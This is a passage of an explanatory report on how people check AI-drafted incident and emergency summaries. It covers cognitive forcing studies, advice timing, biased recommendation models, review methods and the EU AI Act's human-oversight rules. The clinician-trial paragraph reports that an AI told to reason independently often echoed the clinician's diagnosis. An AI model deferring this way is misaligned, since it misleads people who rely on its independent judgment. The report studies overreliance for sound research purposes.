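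Suppose each minute of delay in the invented checkout incident costs $1,000 in lost sales, and checking the draft takes two minutes. One draft in ten contains an error that would cost $50,000 if the manager acted on it, and the check catches 60% of such errors. The check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $3,000 on average and costs $2,000, so it is worth doing. It would not be worth doing if it took four minutes, or if only one draft in 20 contained such an error.

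A responder can sometimes act and check at the same time. In the ladder case, the dispatcher can send one crew immediately and search the transcript for any mention of a second patient while the crew is driving. This works when the first step is useful regardless of what the responder finds.

Organizations can also choose whether a model writes a draft for someone to edit, holds its draft back until that person has made a judgment, or organizes the information without recommending anything.

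### Editing a machine's draft

In most incident products, a person edits the AI's draft. Google's analysts preferred edited drafts to colleagues' original summaries, though Kramer et al. found no significant time savings. Editors may accept the AI's account too easily because they read it before forming their own.

Cognitive forcing is a way of designing software so that people have to think before they accept its output. The software might make them wait, answer a question or commit to their own judgment first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 online participants. The participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, such as analyzing product reviews, and three of the five contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind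 the AI's plan, and another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed outputs than people who answered the what-if questions (p = 0.008), but no group differed significantly from the control group on this measure. The abstract calls the assumptions questions the most effective at reducing overreliance, yet their only clear advantage was over the what-if questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct review were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). That contradicts the unadjusted results, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate.

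Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, but those who answered them had the worst unadjusted results. Of the forcing experiments, this one is the closest to editing a status report, and its results give a company little reason to add a quiz to its drafting tool.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's has better support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The cognitive forcing designs instead made participants answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

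| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people with no AI did much better on the same meals. Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all meals, so it must have made people reject some correct suggestions. When the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately, by a rough calculation from the table.

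Participants found the systems with forcing more complex. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its suggestion was wrong, so a company that chooses a review screen by user satisfaction could pick the riskier one.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. In the main experiment, 316 online participants had 20 minutes to solve as many logic puzzles as they could by choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants also saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. In the table, an inferior medicine counts as half right, and "flawed advice" means a recommendation of either an inferior or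 a wrong medicine.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No countdown** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | |
| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **Countdown** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | |
| Advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without a countdown, seeing the advice before answering made no significant difference. With a countdown, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster and followed flawed advice more often, but they were about as accurate as those who answered before seeing it.

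Whether to show the advice first depends on how many decisions a person has to make. In 20 minutes, someone who sees the advice first and takes 41 seconds per puzzle can finish about 29 and, at 74% accuracy, get about 22 right. Someone who takes 55 seconds can finish about 22 and get about 17 right. A security analyst with hundreds of alerts may therefore do better with the advice first. A manager who has to decide once whether to take a payment service offline can probably spare the extra 14 seconds.

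The benefit of answering before seeing advice also depends on the person. The researchers divided participants into those who followed a lot of flawed advice and those who followed little. On hard puzzles under the countdown, the first group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The second group was about as accurate either way, so answering first mainly slowed them down. This analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to follow flawed advice was stable enough for the researchers to predict it from the first ten minutes.

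In an earlier experiment with 159 people, participants who had worked under a countdown kept working quickly after it disappeared. Engineers might similarly keep skimming reports after the worst of an outage is over, when they have time to read them.

Forcing people to think before they accept AI advice has failed in other studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

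A person who goes first can also influence the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and an AI each assessed a case. The AI then wrote a synthesis noting where they agreed and disagreed. The paper reports accuracy of 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians using conventional resources.

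The AI had instructions to reason independently, but it often repeated what the clinician had written. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's 48% of the time when the AI answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first.

A tool that summarizes an incident channel reads an engineer's guess, such as "maybe the 13:50 deploy?", before it writes its summary. If the summary agrees with the engineer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the engineer is right. To get a more independent opinion, someone would have to give a model the measurements without the engineer's guess.

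### Organizing information without recommending

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to reading a status report under pressure. In it, 35 medical providers from six US health systems, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. The researchers based the cases on real patients at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., and chose ones in which the right treatment was hard to judge.

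In each case, a recorded voice read the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings over about a minute and a half, while a monitor showed the child's vital signs. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide which life-saving treatments the child needed. The researchers analyzed the decisions about blood transfusion and brain surgery.

Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display listed findings and marked the abnormal ones as the voice read them out. In the remaining six, the display also showed risk estimates and recommendations after the voice stopped. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. They excluded one participant who had trouble with the videos, which left 816 decisions.

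| Support | Correct, answered before the voice stopped | Correct, answered afterwards | Odds ratio compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | |
| Information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (p = 0.33) |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (p = 0.01) |

The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher when the AI display gave both information and recommendations than when there was no AI. This was the only significant improvement. But that display did not differ significantly from the one that gave information alone (p = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations helps. Neither display slowed decisions.

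In 134 of the 408 decisions that were supposed to include a recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation did appear, 132 of 203 final decisions were right (65%), compared with 36 of 71 (51%) when a wrong one appeared. Only two people switched to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation, and six more gave a wrong first answer after seeing one. In most of the other errors, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared.

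Participants also rarely changed their answers after seeing a correct recommendation. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times, in less than 4% of the 408 decisions. But accuracy in this condition was at least 8 percentage points higher than with no AI. Some of the difference may come from people who waited for the recommendation before answering, and some from the information display or chance. The paper also lists 15 switches to a wrong answer after a correct recommendation, although its counts for that group don't add up to the stated total.

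In about half of the decisions, participants gave their first answer after the ambulance report and vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their answers. Similarly, a manager may have already decided by the time a complete status report arrives.

Eighteen participants had considered the recommendations and 12 had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think." Others worried about the legal consequences of going against a recommendation, or thought junior doctors might be afraid to do so.

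Participants were less wary of the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective." This is worrying because, as a few participants pointed out, a summary can mislead by what it emphasizes or leaves out. Mastrianni and colleagues planted errors only in the recommendations, so they could not test whether anyone would notice errors in the summary. They suggest also displaying which information nobody has collected yet. The line about the missing European data in the checkout report does this.

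Recommendations can do more harm if the system's errors follow a pattern. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, which they were to do only if they thought the man might turn violent.

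Most participants also received advice from a language model. Some models treated everyone alike, while the researchers trained others to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag shown only if the model detected a risk of violence. The table shows how strongly suggesting police help affected decisions, with 1 meaning no effect.

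| Odds ratio for calling the police | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 (not significant) |

Without AI, participants treated men of different races and religions alike. When a biased model gave recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion was not mentioned. When the same model gave flags instead, there was no significant difference between the groups.

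But flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased, and non-clinicians made no significant use of them. An emergency center that has measured its tool's errors and found few may lose something by removing recommendations, while a center that doesn't know its tool's error rate has more reason to leave them out. Participants in this study read accurate summaries, so flags may not protect a dispatcher whose summary is wrong.

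### Links, spot checks, approvers and drills

A reviewer needs a quick way to compare a draft with the evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The studies didn't test links, but if the same holds for links, one from a figure such as "8%" to the error chart should help, while one to a two-hour call recording probably won't.

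Spot checks take little effort but can easily miss an error. If one of a draft's 12 statements is wrong and a reviewer checks three at random, the reviewer has only a 25% chance of checking that one. It is better to start with the statements the decision depends on. Even then, checking numbers would do little to catch a wrong cause, which the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests is harder to recognize than a wrong digit.

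To find missing details, the reviewer has to pick entries from the channel and look for them in the draft. The original checkout draft omits two of the channel's six entries. A reviewer who picked two entries at random would have a 1 − (4/6 × 3/5) = 60% chance of finding at least one omission.

Naming an approver makes clear who is responsible for the check. Sharing responsibility between two people may not help much, since pairs in Skitka's flight simulation made as many errors as students who flew alone. In the checkout incident, the approver should be someone other than the engineer who suspected the deployment. The approval could list what that person checked, for example "error rates and European data checked at 14:22."

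Drills with planted errors can show whether these checks work. A company might give 20 reviewers a draft that says European payments are normal when the incident channel shows that no data is arriving. If 12 approve it, the company can add a link or a required check and try again with a similar error. Drills also give people practice. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and recall of the case suffered.

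The Hawaii alert began with an exercise, which is a reason to keep planted errors out of live systems. An engineer who read a planted statement such as "European payments are normal" during an outage could believe it.

| Method | Closest evidence | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Studies of explanations | 731 participants in five studies |
| Spot checks of figures | Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures | 2,784 online workers |
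| Named approver | Skitka's comparison of individuals and pairs | Students |
| Drills with planted errors | Experiments that used planted errors to measure reliance, including those by Ghosh and colleagues and Mastrianni and colleagues | Online participants and medical providers |

None of these experiments tested the method on responders checking a status report. The experiments with planted errors measured how people reviewed AI output but did not test whether they improved with practice.

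### Whether writing is part of understanding

All of these methods assume that someone who did not write a report can check it properly. Lorin Hochstein, a software reliability engineer, doubts this in a June 2026 blog post, *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*. Hochstein argues that people discover how little they understand something only when they try to explain it in their own words. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to ask whether it fits the evidence.

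Hochstein has no objection to using models for the tedious work of gathering a report's material. The danger is a plausible account that includes an invented connection between two systems or omits one that mattered. People who use a model to save effort are unlikely to put much effort into checking its text. The model also won't talk to the people involved.

In Hochstein's view, this makes AI-written incident reports more dangerous than AI-written code or AI diagnosis during an outage. Code can be tested, and engineers can see whether a diagnosis helps end the outage, but a wrong explanation in a report can go unnoticed because nothing obviously breaks.

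The post is about reports written after an incident, when the writers have days to think. During an incident, an engineer who stops to write is not repairing anything, so there is a good case for letting a model write the report. A live report also gets some of the testing that Hochstein thinks later reports lack. For example, if the draft blames the deployment and errors continue after the rollback, readers will see that something is wrong.

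How much time drafting tools save is less clear. If each draft saves a minute, as it may have for Google's analysts, using the tool for an update every 15 minutes during a three-hour outage would save only 12 minutes. That might be worthwhile for an engineer working alone at night. In a larger team, writing the update by hand could be the one task that makes somebody stop and notice, for example, that database lag began before the deployment.

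A model could fill in the times, measurements and completed actions, while a person writes the sentence about the cause and the sentence about what nobody knows. In the checkout incident, the model got those two sentences wrong or left them out, and they would take a person perhaps a minute to write. Dividing the work this way would also require at least one person to form a view before approving the report. None of the experiments described here tested this division.

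### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its emergency category includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritize their dispatch, and triage emergency patients. A tool that reports on an online shop's outage does not fall into this category. Software used as a safety component in operating critical infrastructure, such as an electricity or water supply, can be high-risk under a separate category.

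Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which is called automation bias in the article. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

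The Act doesn't specify how a dispatcher should check a summary. Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself, since the students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite knowing it could be wrong. A center could train every dispatcher on automation bias and provide an override button without giving them time to open the transcript.

Under the original text, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Emergency centers should confirm which date now applies.

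It may also be unclear whether a drafting tool is covered. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. A vendor could argue that summarizing a call is only preparation, but in the ladder case the summary influenced the dispatcher's decision to send one crew, because it mentioned one patient.
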